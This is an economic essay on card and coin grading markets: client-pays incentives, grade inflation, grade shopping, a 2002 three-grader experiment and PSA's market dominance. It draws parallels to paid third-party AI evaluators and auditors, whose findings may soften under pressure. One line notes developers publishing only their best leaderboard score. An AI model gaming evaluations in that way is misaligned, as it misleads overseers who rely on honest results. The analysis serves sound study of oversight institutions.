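# What collectibles grading markets reveal about the incentives of third-party AI evaluators

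## How certifiers earn money and why their grades can bend

A certifier is an outside body that judges the quality of something for people who cannot judge it themselves. Moody's rates bonds, accounting firms audit company books, and Professional Sports Authenticator (PSA), the largest company in its trade, grades baseball cards from 1 to 10. Often the party being judged chooses and pays the certifier. This arrangement, called client-pays, gives the certifier a reason to please the people it judges, and buyers have to hope that some other reason outweighs it. The same worry applies to companies that develop advanced AI systems, which have begun to let outside bodies test their models and examine their safety practices, usually under contracts that the developers negotiate themselves. Card and coin graders have worked under client-pays for about forty years, on goods simple enough that an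 owner can check a grade by submitting the same item twice.

### Why the seller pays

The price of a trading card depends on the player, the card's scarcity and its condition. The owner can inspect the condition closely, but a buyer on eBay sees only a photograph. Buyers who cannot tell good copies from bad will offer only an average price. Owners of the best copies then decline to sell, which lowers the average quality on offer and leads buyers to offer even less. Economists call this the lemons problem, after George Akerlof's 1970 paper. *That's News to Me! Information Revelation in Professional Certification Markets* (Jin, Kato and List, 2006) treats card grading as a remedy. It links the surge in demand for grading after 1998 to the internet, which brought together strangers who could not inspect each other's cards. Grading can help experts too, since two experienced dealers will often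 disagree about the same card.

Sellers pay for grading even though buyers are the ones who lack the information. One reason is free riding. A published grade informs everyone who reads it, so each buyer would rather wait for another to pay. *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* (Cole and Cooley, 2023) models credit ratings paid for by investors and by issuers, and finds that payment by investors is efficient if it can overcome free riding but otherwise yields too few ratings. John Moody started the bond-rating business in 1909 by charging investors, and according to the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, the agencies switched to charging bond issuers in the early 1970s.

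*Certification and Market Transparency* (Stahl and Strausz, 2017) makes a more favorable case for having sellers pay for certification. Buyers use certification to inspect quality, while sellers use it to signal quality. If owners of good cards routinely have them graded, a buyer can also draw conclusions about an expensive card that has no grade. A certifier paid by buyers profits from keeping quality obscure, because obscurity raises the demand for inspections. Stahl and Strausz conclude that seller certification is preferable wherever transparency benefits society. Having sellers pay therefore has advantages that would be lost if rules abolished it, but those advantages depend on buyers being able to believe the grade.

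### Slabs, scales and second tries

A PSA grader first checks that a card is genuine and that nobody has trimmed or recolored it, then grades its condition. The company seals the card in a hard plastic case that shows tampering if opened. Collectors call the sealed card a slab. Its label carries the grade and a number that anyone can look up online. PSA (2026) reports an output of about 90,000 cards a day, up from about 15,000 in 2021.

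On the 10-point card scale, a 10 is a virtually perfect card with four sharp corners, full gloss, and an image centered on the front to within about 55/45 to 60/40. A 9 may have one minor flaw, such as a very slight wax stain on the back, according to *PSA Grading Standards*, an article in the company's magazine. Most of the trade takes place near the top of the scale. Of the sportscards from 2017 or later that PSA has graded since 2018, about 90 percent received an 8 or higher, partly because owners do not pay to have poor copies graded. PSA also tells owners that they may be unable to see the differences between its grades. A large price gap can therefore rest on a difference that neither the buyer nor the seller can see.

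Coins are graded on a 70-point scale that the coin scholar William Sheldon devised in 1948, on the theory that a 70 would be worth seventy times as much as a 1. The Professional Coin Grading Service, or PCGS, built its standards on that scale when it introduced slabs for coins in 1986. A coin graded 1 is so worn that only its type, date and mintmark can be identified. Grades from 60 to 70, written MS for "Mint State", are for coins that never circulated, and range from covered with marks to flawless. Roughly, an MS-64 coin has scattered marks, while an MS-65 has minor ones, mostly outside the areas that draw the eye.

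An owner who dislikes a grade can break open the slab and send the item back, a practice called resubmission. *Get Cracking on 'Crack-Outs'* (Travers, 2006), a coin expert's guide to the practice, follows an 1881 silver dollar that the Numismatic Guaranty Corporation (NGC), a rival of PCGS, graded MS-64 in 1987. The owner resubmitted it in its holder, and it came back MS-65. Travers then removed it from the holder and submitted it again, and it came back MS-67. Grading companies also sell a less risky way to seek a higher grade. PCGS, for example, offers a regrade service in which it removes the coin from its slab, grades it again and promises never to lower the grade.

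Fees also depend more on grades than they used to. In 2002 graders charged between $6 and $20 a card, whatever the result, as Jin and colleagues record. PSA's *Trading Card Authentication and Grading* now lists prices from $31.99 for a card insured for up to $500 to $599 for one insured for up to $10,000. If a card turns out after grading to be worth more than its tier allows, PSA moves it to a higher tier and bills the owner for the difference. Suppose an owner pays $39.99 for a card that would be worth $400 as a 9 and $1,400 as a 10. A 9 would add nothing to the bill, but a 10 would move the card to the $79.99 tier. PCGS links the fee to the grade more directly, since its Reconsideration service adds a charge of 1 percent of the coin's final value only if the grade goes up. Both charges have an innocent explanation, because a certifier that insures or guarantees valuable goods takes on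 more risk as their value rises. Even so, they let the certifier earn more by grading generously.

### Four ways a grade can bend

Grade inflation means that the same quality earns a higher grade than it did before. Travers reports that Maurice Rosen, who publishes a coin newsletter, had 88 common twenty-dollar gold pieces removed from their late-1980s holders and regraded by PCGS. Two kept their grade, 86 rose and none fell, for an average gain of 1.52 points and a combined gain of $22,400 at dealers' bid prices. The coins could not have improved in their holders, and if graders had merely been inconsistent, some grades should have fallen. The average gain does overstate the drift for coins in general, since Rosen chose holders from a period known for strict grading, and NGC rather than PCGS had originally graded just under half of the coins.

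Repeat-customer leniency is easier treatment of clients who bring, or may bring, a lot of business. Imagine a dealer who sends in thousands of cards a year and complains about getting too many 9s. The dealer's next batch has forty cards on the line between 9 and 10, and the grader gives them all 10s but doesn't do the same for a collector with three cards. To prevent this, PSA uses tracking numbers and generic packaging so that graders don't know whose card they hold, according to BaseballCardPedia, a hobby wiki. This stops a grader from favoring a friend, but a manager who knows where a batch came from could still ask for a softer standard.

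Grade shopping means submitting an item to several certifiers, or to one certifier several times, and showing only the best result. Jin and colleagues describe how an owner might do this with PSA and two competitors, Beckett Grading Services (BGS) and Sportscard Guaranty (SGC). The owner sends a card to BGS, cracks it out of its case and tries PSA if the grade is below 9.5, then cracks it out again and tries SGC if PSA gives less than a 10. Grade shopping can work even if nobody cheats. Suppose a borderline card has an independent 30 percent chance of a 10 at each of three companies. An owner who stops at the first 10 will get one about 66 percent of the time (1 − 0.7³), and the buyer sees only the last grade.

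Reputation lock-in keeps a certifier in the lead because everyone already trades on its grades, even if a rival is more accurate. A collector may think BGS judges corners better and still use PSA, because the next buyer will pay more for a PSA 10. Jin and colleagues found BGS more precise in a 2002 experiment, but PSA was still the dominant company. Lock-in can also keep a grading standard from changing. PSA slabs carried no date of grading, so old and new ones traded side by side, and a visible change in the standard would have upset the owners of millions of dollars' worth of cards.

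### When strictness pays

Against these pressures stands the fear of getting caught. A certifier that cares only about money will stay strict if

q × L > G

where q is the chance that leniency comes to light, L is what the certifier loses if it does, and G is the future fees that leniency secures. The left side is the expected cost of bending and the right side is the reward.

A hypothetical dealer sends a certifier 10,000 cards a year at $25 each, or $250,000 in fees. Leniency keeps this dealer for four more years, so the gain from it, G, is $1 million. If the leniency were exposed, other customers would leave and the certifier would lose $50 million. Strictness is then more profitable only if q, the chance of exposure, exceeds 2 percent. The $25 fee is close to the $24.99 that PSA charged for bulk orders until it paused them in June 2026. PSA's *Bulk Grading Is Back* gives a new price of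 $31.99 and a limit of 50 such cards a month per member, so a real dealer of this size would need a more expensive service. At $39.99 a card, G rises to about $1.6 million and the threshold to 3.2 percent.

The 2 percent threshold is sensitive to its inputs. G should strictly be profit, so if grading costs take 60 percent of the fees, the threshold drops to 0.8 percent. If customers have nowhere better to go, a scandal might cost the certifier only $5 million, and q must then exceed 20 percent. If fifty dealers of this size all expect the same favor, G reaches $50 million, and unless L grows as well, no chance of exposure is high enough to keep the certifier honest. However, widespread leniency is presumably easier to detect than a single favor, which would raise q.

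The condition also assumes that graders choose to be lenient, but much leniency may be unintentional. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that when auditors compete for contracts from the companies they examine, they can favor the client consciously or unconsciously. The threat of exposure won't deter a grader who sincerely sees a 10, because that grader doesn't know the grade is too high. Such bias can also come from sources other than money. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), a paper on private bodies that would assess AI companies with government approval, treats financial conflicts as manageable through disclosure and recusal. It finds political and ideological conflicts harder to identify, and calls for research on how cognitive bias affects AI evaluators' judgments.

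Leniency is also hard to tell from honest error. PSA's *Grading Standards* describes most of grading as objective but leaves room for "eye appeal" and for what the market will accept. A slightly off-center 1955 Sandy Koufax card may pass because its yellow background blends into the border, while a 1957 Koufax that measures within the printed limits may fail because white borders against a dark picture make the tilt obvious. Both calls are defensible, so one generous 10 doesn't prove leniency. Proof would take a pattern across many cards, and finding it requires a backcheck, an independent repeat of the certifier's work. Where nobody runs one, q may be close to zero however large L is.

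### AI evaluators and AI auditors

An AI evaluator is an outside body that tests an AI model or assesses its risks. An AI auditor checks whether a developer or user of AI meets a stated standard or its own commitments. Like the buyer on eBay, the people who rely on their findings cannot check for themselves. Brundage and colleagues name customers, policymakers, investors and insurers, who need to know whether promised safeguards exist even though many of the relevant details are confidential. Developers also use the findings, sometimes to fix a problem before release.

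Testing a model is different from auditing a company. In a typical test, the evaluator sends tasks to the model through an API, the interface that outside software uses to reach it, and records what the model can do or tends to do, such as whether it helps with a cyberattack or deceives its user. But if the developer says its staff review every alarm from the software that monitors its AI agents, prompting the model won't show whether that is true. An auditor would need logs, documents and interviews to check, and could find all of them in order at a company whose model is dangerous. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites legal texts that call for each kind of evaluation. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks the companies that sign it to have independent external evaluators test their models. An Illinois law, SB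 315, requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law's requirements.

The same organization can do both kinds of work, and Brundage and colleagues call both "assessment." They describe a field funded by philanthropy and payments from AI companies. Developers take part voluntarily and have considerable say over the terms. An evaluator that wants to examine the next model has to keep a working relationship with the company building it, which may create pressure to soften or omit a finding. For a nonprofit that charges no fee, G would be access to the next model.

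## An experiment that sent the same sportscards to three graders

In 2002 Jin and colleagues sent the same cards to PSA, SGC, BGS and three experienced dealers, and compared the grades. They treat PSA as a monopolist from 1987 until SGC and then BGS entered the market in 1999. That is roughly right, although PostWarCards (2026), in *The Post War Cards Newsletter #393*, reproduces a 1990 advertisement in which a company called ACU-CARD offered grading for $10 to $40. The experiment therefore compares an established grader with two newer rivals, both of which PSA's parent company later bought.

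### How the cards traveled

In February 2002, the researchers divided 216 cards into nine groups of 24. They sent each group to one of the dealers, whom they call Kevin, Rick and Rodney, and then to one of the grading companies. Over three rounds they rotated the groups until all six graders had seen every card. After each company returned its cards, the researchers wrote down the grades, chiseled off the plastic and passed the bare cards on. They ruined four cards this way, which left 212. Handling can also wear corners too slightly to notice, and the rotation kept any one company from always getting the most worn cards.

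None of the companies knew about the experiment. The researchers used different customer names and addresses in each round and paid ordinary fees of $8 a card to PSA, $6.50 to SGC and $9 to BGS. Kevin had been a dealer for eight years, and Rick and Rodney for fourteen each.

PSA gave 134 of the cards a 9, 66 an 8 and only 11 a 10. BGS gave 40 cards a 9 and no card a higher grade. Its most common grade was 8.5, which PSA did not offer at the time. Because a 9 from one company need not mean the same as a 9 from another, the researchers compared rankings instead of grades. They checked whether two graders put each of the 22,366 possible pairs of cards in the same order. Two graders disagree strongly if one ranks card A above card B and the other ranks B above A. Any two of the companies disagreed strongly on roughly 5 to 7 percent of pairs, and any two of the dealers on 10 to 13 percent.

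This measure favors PSA because two cards with the same grade cannot produce a strong disagreement, and PSA gave the same grade to 63 percent of the cards. Jin and colleagues needed a model to separate a grader's consistency from the coarseness of its scale.

### Noise and cutoffs

The model gives each card a true quality q, on a scale from 0 to 1. A grader never observes q directly, only a signal

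s = q + e

where e is a random error that averages zero. The typical size of this error, its standard deviation σ, is the grader's noise. The grader compares the signal with a set of cutoffs and assigns a grade. PSA's estimated cutoffs are 0.569 for a 9 and 0.973 for a 10, so a signal of 0.80 earns a 9. Strictness depends on where the cutoffs lie, while precision depends on σ. A grader can therefore be strict but erratic, or generous but consistent.

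| Grader | Noise (σ) | Cutoff for a 9 | Cutoff for a 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGS | 0.091 | 0.792 | gave no 10s |
| SGC | 0.122 | 0.578 | 0.915 |
| Rodney | 0.151 | 0.632 | gave no 10s |
| PSA | 0.155 | 0.569 | 0.973 |
| Rick | 0.162 | 0.755 | gave no 10s |
| Kevin | 0.252 | 0.900 | gave no 10s |

PSA was about as noisy as the two dealers with fourteen years of experience. BGS was the most precise of the six, and its lead over PSA is statistically significant, though its lead over SGC is not. The two entrants, SGC and BGS, used different strategies in setting their cutoffs. SGC set its 9 and 10 about where PSA did and added half grades below 9. BGS made its top grades harder to get, so a BGS 9 falls between a PSA 9 and a PSA 10.

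Because of the noise, an owner can get an 8 or a 10 for a card with a true quality of 0.84, well inside PSA's range for a 9. On these estimates, PSA will give the card a 9 about 76 percent of the time, a 10 about 20 percent, and an 8 about 4 percent. If PSA kept its cutoffs but were as precise as BGS, the chance of a 10 would fall to about 7 percent.

These figures measure agreement among graders, since nobody knows a card's true quality, so they would not reveal an error common to all six. Jin and colleagues argue that the companies had no blind spot of their own, because they disagreed with the dealers no more than the dealers disagreed with each other. Each card went to PSA only once, so the 20 percent chance of a 10 is an inference from PSA's disagreements with other graders.

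Each company graded each card only once, so the experiment cannot show whether standards changed over time. Jin and colleagues believe that PSA's had not, because experienced dealers told them so and because they reason that PSA would gain nothing from a change too small for the market to notice. The dealers' word is some evidence, but the reasoning is weak because owners pay for grading, and a slightly more lenient standard could please them even if buyers never noticed it.

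The experiment also doesn't show whether the companies favor repeat customers. The invented names kept the companies from recognizing a test, but they also made every batch appear to come from an ordinary customer. A test for favoritism would need matched cards, half submitted through the account of a dealer who sends in thousands a year and half through a newcomer's.

### What buyers learned from the grades

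A certifier has little reason to invest in precision if buyers can't recognize it. Jin and colleagues checked whether buyers did, using prices for 32 baseball cards between February 2002 and October 2003 from the Beckett price guides, which collect prices from about 110 dealers. On average, a PSA 9 sold for 2.1 times the price of the same card in a PSA 8 holder, a BGS 9 for 2.8 times and a BGS 9.5 for 12.3 times. For PSA and BGS, the order of the prices matched the order of the estimated cutoffs throughout. Three or four years after BGS opened, traders had worked out without an experiment that a BGS 9 was harder to get than a PSA 9.

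SGC was an exception. Its cards usually sold for much less than PSA cards with the same grade, even though the two companies' cutoffs were statistically indistinguishable and SGC's estimated noise was, if anything, lower. The researchers suggest that their samples were too small or that PSA had an advantage from being first. If PSA did, this is reputation lock-in, because owners lost money by choosing a certifier that was at least as good. BGS did better, perhaps because it offered top grades that PSA did not.

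An earlier experiment shows that non-dealers needed the grades more than dealers did. At a card show in 1997, the same team auctioned four ungraded cards, bought them back from the winners, had PSA grade them on the spot for $50 each and auctioned them again to new bidders. Fifteen dealers and fifteen other visitors bid in each auction. For a 1989 Ken Griffey Jr. card, the typical non-dealer guessed that PSA would give it a 5.5, while the typical dealer correctly guessed 8. Once the grade was public, the average bid from non-dealers rose from $36.70 to $65.00, while the average from dealers barely moved, from $45.30 to $47.60. The pattern was similar for two of the other three cards. On the fourth, a 1989 Sanders card, non-dealers had guessed the grade correctly and their average bid did not change significantly.

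The test had only fifteen dealers per auction, so it could have missed a small effect on dealers. Still, the result fits the noise estimates, since a dealer with fourteen years of experience could judge a card about as well as PSA could. A grade can therefore be valuable to the public without helping experts much. The buyers who depend most on a grade are also the least able to notice if it is too high.

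Without a grader, buyers have only the seller's word for a card's condition. Jin and Kato (2005), in *Price, Quality and Reputation*, tested how reliable that word was on eBay. They followed 1,124 auctions of five well-known rookie cards over seven months in 2001. Among ungraded cards, those that sellers described as a 9 sold for 33 percent more than those described as below 9, and those described as a 10 sold for 51 percent more. Jin and Kato then bought 107 ungraded cards, about half from sellers with the boldest claims and half from sellers with modest claims or none, and had BGS grade the cards that arrived. The genuine cards had an average grade of 7.30 in the bold group and 7.37 in the modest group. Of the eleven cards that never arrived or were counterfeit, nine came from the bold group.

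Highly rated sellers were less likely to cheat outright, but the genuine cards they sent were no better than anyone else's. Sellers could also build and discard ratings easily. One seller completed seven auctions honestly, waited until eBay had deleted the details, and then defrauded buyers in 25 of the next 27 auctions before abandoning the account. In *The value of assurance service*, Sinason, Webber and Nikitkov (2009) later compared paired eBay listings and found that buyers paid significantly more for a card with a third-party grade than for one with only the seller's description.

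Kido and Ohtsubo (2026) qualify this picture with a much larger study, *Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms*. They collected 960,029 fixed-price eBay listings of Pokémon cards from the second half of 2025. About 4 percent were for PSA-graded cards, 33 percent gave the seller's own description of the condition, such as "near mint," and the rest made no claim about condition. They scored each seller's reputation from eBay feedback and compared prices with the card's usual market price. Among cards that sold, a one-point higher reputation score went with a price about 8 percent higher when the seller had described the condition, but about 7 percent lower when PSA had graded the card.

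They explain the contrast by how much a seller would lose by lying. Suppose a card in top condition is worth $100 and a poor copy nothing, and that 30 percent of cards are good. The owner of a poor copy gets $30, the average, by making no claim and $100 by falsely claiming top condition, so lying gains $70. A seller whose reputation is worth $200 in future sales will stay honest, and buyers can believe the claim. A new seller with little to lose will lie, and can gain buyers' trust only by paying for certification. For an expensive card, even a good reputation may not be enough to keep a seller honest. In the listings, too, sellers with weak reputations and valuable cards were the most likely to use PSA.

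The model does not explain the lower prices, because it predicts that reputation makes no difference to the price of a certified card. Kido and Ohtsubo suggest that established sellers accept smaller margins on certified cards to sell more of them. They did not buy any cards, so they can show that buyers paid more for reputable sellers' claims but not whether those claims were true. Jin and Kato had found no sign in 2001 that buyers put more trust in claims from highly rated sellers, though they had data on only 372 ungraded cards.

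The signaling model also assumes that a poor card can never get a certificate. The 2002 experiment shows that this assumption overstates how reliable graders are. Once buyers stop considering who the seller is, they depend entirely on the certifier for protection, and therefore on whatever makes it careful or careless.

### Monopoly and competition in theory

Card grading also offers a rare test of a theory about how much certifiers choose to reveal. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, showed that a monopoly certifier may do best by revealing only whether quality exceeds a minimal standard, and can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

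Suppose card values are spread evenly from $0 to $100, and owners know what their cards are worth but buyers do not. The certifier stamps every card worth more than nothing. Buyers assume that a card without a stamp is worthless and pay $50, the average, for a card with one. Every owner then needs the stamp, even the owner of a $99 card, and the certifier can charge almost $50 for it.

Suppose the certifier publishes exact values instead. Owners of poor cards would rather skip the fee and sell among the uncertified cards. The most profitable fee is now $25, and only owners of cards worth more than $50 will pay it. Uncertified cards are worth $25 on average, so the owner of a $50 card gets $25 either way, after the fee. The certifier earns an average of $12.50 per card, about a quarter of what it made by revealing almost nothing.

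A rival can break up this arrangement by offering the owner of the $99 card a certificate of its exact value for $10, which leaves that owner with $89 instead of almost nothing. As the best cards leave, the average value behind the old stamp falls, and owners of the next-best cards have reason to switch too. Lizzeri showed that this kind of competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything.

The card market fits the second half of the theory better than the first. PSA used a ten-point scale even when it had no serious rival, although nearly all the grades it gave modern cards in the experiment were 8s, 9s or 10s. In Lizzeri's model, the certifier sees quality perfectly and at no cost, and buyers know nothing about the particular item. Guerra (2001), in *Certification Disclosure and Informational Efficiency*, assumed that buyers have rough estimates of their own, as collectors do, and found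 that even a monopolist would then issue ordered grades. But making the model more realistic does not always lead to ordered grades. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2018), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, assumed that sellers are also unsure of quality and can choose which test to take, and concluded that simple pass/fail tests would probably dominate.

*Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026) finds that a certifier with imperfect measurements can no longer take all the gains from trade, but earns more when its measurements are noisier. If that is right, a monopolist has little reason to fix its errors. PSA's noisy grading in 2002 is consistent with this, but old methods or hurried graders could equally explain it.

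The entrants behaved partly as the theory of competition predicts. BGS was more precise than PSA, both entrants used finer scales, and an owner who knew all three grades would learn more than from any one of them. But all three companies still made errors, so the market fell well short of fully revealing the cards' quality. PSA also didn't change its standard, and its fees rose slightly after the entrants arrived.

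Jin and colleagues warn against assuming that new certifiers always raise the quality of information. SGC and BGS benefited from the surge in demand after 1998 and from PSA's commitment to its old standard. Jin and colleagues argue that if either condition had been missing, PSA could have met the new demand itself. An established AI evaluator can change its tests with every new model, so a rival might not have the same opportunity.

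Precise grades at the top of the scale also create a reason to bribe the grader. *Opacity and Honest Certification*, a 2013 paper on certifiers that take bribes, points out that producers have no reason to bribe Lizzeri's monopolist, because a certificate that reveals almost nothing does not favor one producer over another. When a BGS 9.5 sells for more than four times as much as a BGS 9, the owner of a borderline card can gain a lot from a lenient grade or from resubmitting the card.

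### When another try pays

Submitting a card to one company three times works like submitting it once to each of three companies. If a card in a PSA 9 holder has a 20 percent chance of getting a 10 each time, three tries give it about a 49 percent chance (1 − 0.8³). If the owners of 1,000 such cards submit them up to three times, about 490 will end up as 10s, compared with about 200 after one try. The share of 10s more than doubles even though PSA hasn't changed its standard. AI developers can benefit in the same way by privately testing several versions of a model on a leaderboard and publishing only the best score.

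Another try is worth paying for if

p × (price of a 10 − price of a 9) > cost of the try

where p is the chance of a 10. This assumes that a failed try returns another 9. At a 20 percent chance, the price gap has to be more than five times the cost. PSA's pause in June 2026 left $79.99 as its lowest fee, according to Sports Illustrated's *What Kind of Cards You Should Be Grading*, so the smallest gap that justified a try went from about $125, at the old bulk price, to $400. Higher fees discourage resubmission of cheap cards but make little difference for expensive ones, where an inflated grade does the most damage to a buyer.

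In *Third-Party Grading as a Useful Measure of Demand*, Langelett and Wang (2025) studied 282 prices of early-2000s basketball cards, mostly of each year's most valuable rookies. After controlling for the player's record, the number of copies printed and the number for sale, they found that a PSA 10 sold for about 339 percent more than a PSA 8, and a PSA 9 for about 77 percent more. At those rates, a card worth $100 as an 8 would sell for $177 as a 9 and $439 as a 10. A 20 percent chance of getting a 10 instead of a 9 would then be worth about $52 per try, enough to cover a $24.99 fee but not a $79.99 one.

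The incentive was even stronger for some cards in 2001. Jin and Kato give July prices of $150 for a Griffey rookie card graded 9 by PSA and $1,200 for one graded 10. With a fee of $8, trying for a 10 was profitable on average if the chance of getting one was better than about 0.8 percent.

Resubmitting is less attractive in practice, because opening the slab can damage the card and a new grader may give it an 8. Repeated tries are also not independent, since each failure suggests that the card really is a 9. Suppose half of the cards that look promising have a 40 percent chance of a 10 and the other half have no chance. The first try still succeeds 20 percent of the time, but after one failure the chance drops to 15 percent. The chance of getting a 10 within three tries is then 39 percent, compared with 49 percent if the tries were independent. An owner who can tell the two kinds of card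 apart will do much better, which complicates the best-known recent test of PSA.

### The 189-card test

A YouTube creator known as Pokemon Steven took 189 cards that PSA had graded 9 out of their cases and resubmitted them. PSA gave 81 of them, or 43 percent, a 10. MLB Daily Dingers' *PSA Grading Boom Sparks Card Value Explosion* (2025) summarizes these figures from a report by Michael Salfino in The Athletic. Another collector reported higher grades for 11 of 15 resubmitted cards.

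PSA disputes tests of this kind. Its president, Ryan Hoge, suggested that people send in different cards and present them as the originals. Outsiders can't easily rule this out, because a bare card has no serial number and two good copies can look identical in a photograph. The collectors have offered pictures and submission labels as evidence, but these tie a particular card to its new grade only if the pictures show a distinctive mark. Jin and colleagues avoided the problem because they handled the cards themselves and had no channel to promote.

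Even if every card was genuine, the 43 percent does not apply to PSA 9s in general, because someone who pays to have 189 cards regraded has an incentive to pick the ones that look too good for their grade. On the 2002 estimates, a card with a true quality of 0.95, just short of PSA's cutoff for a 10, would get a 10 about 44 percent of the time. A batch of such cards would produce the YouTube result even if PSA's standard had not changed and its grading was no noisier than two decades earlier. A looser standard could also produce it, if PSA had first graded the cards in a stricter period. The number of 10s alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right. The number of cards that came back as 8s would be more informative, just as it mattered that none of Rosen's gold pieces came back with a lower grade.

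MLB Daily Dingers compares the 43 percent with a rate of about 21 percent for all PSA submissions from Topps's 2025 baseball set. The comparison does not help much because the set mixes cards of every quality, while the test used different cards that someone had chosen.

Prices are a rough check on how far collectors believe the result. In 2025 a 2013 Giannis Antetokounmpo rookie card sold for $124 ungraded but only $100 as a PSA 9. The ungraded card might still get a 10, but PSA had already graded the other one below that. If a PSA 10 is worth about twice as much as a 9, as MLB Daily Dingers estimates, a 43 percent chance of a 10 on regrading would be worth about $43, more than the $24.99 fee. Buyers should then have bid up the price of the 9 until it cost more than the ungraded card. The discount suggests that most of them expected a typical 9 to get the same grade again.

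## How PSA kept its lead in card grading

BGS graded more consistently than PSA in the 2002 experiment, but by 2025 PSA was grading more than twenty times as many cards. cllct's *Led by PSA, Collectors corners even more of grading market* (2025), which uses counts from the tracking firm GemRate, puts PSA's output for that year at 18.3 million cards by mid-December, or 71 percent of the market, and BGS's at 789,000. PSA grew slowly at first, taking seven years after it opened in 1991 to grade its first million cards. Joe Orlando, who later ran its parent company, says in Sports Collectors Digest's *Making the grade* that some of the staff seriously considered closing it in the mid-1990s. But when demand took off in 1998, PSA already had a million slabs in circulation, while its new competitors had almost none.

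### Why sellers pay for a PSA slab

A PSA card is easier to price because so many others like it have sold recently, and the PSA price is the one most traders know. cllct found that PSA had graded more than 9,200 of the 10,000 graded cards that sold most often over a year. The highest-ranked BGS card was number 973, and the highest-ranked SGC card was number 1,567. Cards at the bottom of the list sold a little more than fifty times that year, so someone pricing an SGC copy of a popular card will often have less than one sale a week to go by.

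PSA cards also sell for more. Sports Cards Nonsense's *Downgrading* compared sales of the same low-priced rookie cards, including Juan Soto's and Brock Purdy's, matching the sales by date, seller and picture. It followed a similar comparison by the same author in September 2022. The figures are multiples of an ungraded copy's price.

| Holder and grade | September 2022 | Later comparison |
|---|---|---|
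| PSA 10 | 5.2 | 3.99 |
| SGC 10 | 3.6 | 2.67 |
| BGS 9.5 | 3.1 | 2.59 |

The value of grading fell at all three companies, but PSA's premium over SGC grew slightly, from 44 to 49 percent. CGC Cards, a newer company that began as a comic-book grader, had too few sales to include in 2022, so the evidence on its prices is indirect. In 2025 it graded about 18 percent of all cards, but its cards accounted for only 4 percent of eBay spending on graded cards, compared with 82 percent for PSA's. CGC is strongest in Pokémon and similar games, so some of this gap may reflect the kinds of cards its customers send in rather than lower prices for the same card.

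A rival would find it very hard to overcome a premium this large by cutting its fees. On the later figures, a card worth $25 ungraded would sell for about $100 as a PSA 10 and $67 as an SGC 10. Suppose the owner has an 80 percent chance of a 10 at either company, and eBay keeps 13 percent of the sale. Choosing PSA is then worth about $23 more per card. Grading cost about $15 at the time, so SGC could have graded the card for free and still been the worse choice. SGC could offer speed, which matters to an owner who wants to sell while a player is doing well.

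Collectors also have reasons to stay with PSA. Its registry lets them list their PSA-graded cards and compare their collections with other people's. A collector with half a set in PSA holders will probably want the other half to match. Jeromy Murray, a Beckett executive, told Sports Collectors Digest that loyalty to the registry made it hard to win over collectors of older cards. If buyers lose interest in cards graded by a rival, the owners may break the cards out of their holders and send them to PSA, which makes the rival's graded cards rarer and harder to price.

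### Old slabs and the grading standard

By the spring of 2020, PSA had certified about 80 million cards, autographs and other items. Making a 10 easier to get would lower the value of existing 10s, and announcing a stricter standard would make buyers doubt them. PSA's labels don't show the grading date, so buyers can't simply discount cards from a lenient period, although an old label design gives a rough idea of when a card was graded.

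PSA also guarantees its grades. If it concludes that a grade was too high, it buys the card or pays the difference in value. *PSA downgrades Wilt Chamberlain rookie, $800k loss in new grade* describes a case in which the owner of a Chamberlain card with an old PSA 10 label sent it in for a new holder, and PSA gave it a 10 again. The card then sold for $976,000. The buyer doubted the grade and asked for a review, and PSA lowered it to a 9. The last PSA 9 at public auction had sold for $132,000. PSA compensated the buyer, though the amount is not public. The guarantee discourages PSA from grading generously, but also from scrutinizing its old grades.

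PSA's standard may have become stricter anyway. Derek Grady, a former SGC grader who went on to run grading at Heritage Auctions, told Sports Collectors Digest that most of the cards PSA graded 8 in its early days would now get a lower grade because standards have tightened. This is the opposite of grade inflation, and of what Rosen found with his gold coins. The evidence is weak, since Grady once worked for a competitor and gave no count, but it suggests that despite lock-in, a grader can become stricter with new cards while leaving old labels alone. The missing dates help old and new 8s sell at the same price.

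### Why precision did not win the market for BGS

For several years BGS beat PSA in part of the market. Bates (2025) writes in *Collectors concerned over Beckett acquisition, legal experts raise monopoly question* that collectors preferred a BGS 9.5 to a PSA 10 from about 2008, and that this changed around 2015. Even in 2020, Murray claimed that most people would name Beckett as the best choice for modern cards. PSA's head start therefore wasn't the only factor, and it probably mattered least for new cards, which had no existing stock of PSA slabs.

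All Vintage Cards' *Card Grading Wars* blames BGS's decline on a mistake during the pandemic, when its cheapest service cost $125 a card for nearly 18 months and customers left for good. The price must have hurt BGS, but PSA also stopped offering its cheaper services, and some of its customers waited 12 to 18 months for their cards. According to PSA's *Customer Communication Center* (2023), its regular service came back in December 2021 at $100 a card, and bulk grading only in September 2022. PSA still came out of the pandemic with a larger lead. Owners could accept high fees and long waits if they expected a PSA holder to earn the money back, which they no longer expected of a BGS holder. If Bates is right about 2015, BGS was also losing its appeal well before it raised the price.

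Precision may not have helped BGS much. Buyers had learned that its high grades were hard to get, but they couldn't see how often it would give the same card a different grade on another day. The owner of a borderline card may even prefer a less consistent grader, because they can sell the card if the grade is too high and resubmit it if the grade is too low. BGS may also no longer have been the more precise grader by the time it lost its customers, since the precision estimates date from 2002.

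The companies have also become more alike. PSA added half grades in 2008. SGC dropped its 100-point scale in 2018 because, its owner said, people were used to grades from 1 to 10. CGC began grading cards in 2020 and was second in volume by 2025, but mostly outside sports. On a list of 100 iconic cards, nearly all of them sportscards, it accounts for only about 1 percent of the slabs.

### How Collectors bought SGC and Beckett

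PSA's parent company, Collectors, bought SGC in February 2024. SGC was then growing quickly, with prices as low as $15 and estimated waits of five to ten business days, according to a lawsuit described in Liz Morton's *PSA, Collectors Face Growing Legal Challenges Over Card Grading Power*. SGC graded a record 194,000 cards that July. Its monthly volume then fell from 153,000 cards in July 2025 to about 41,000 in December, according to GemRate figures in cllct's *Collectors president lays out plans for Beckett, SGC under company's new umbrella* (2026). Collectors had planned to turn SGC into a smaller "boutique" brand. Its president, Ryan Hoge, said that the company never meant to scale SGC down to nothing and was now adding capacity.

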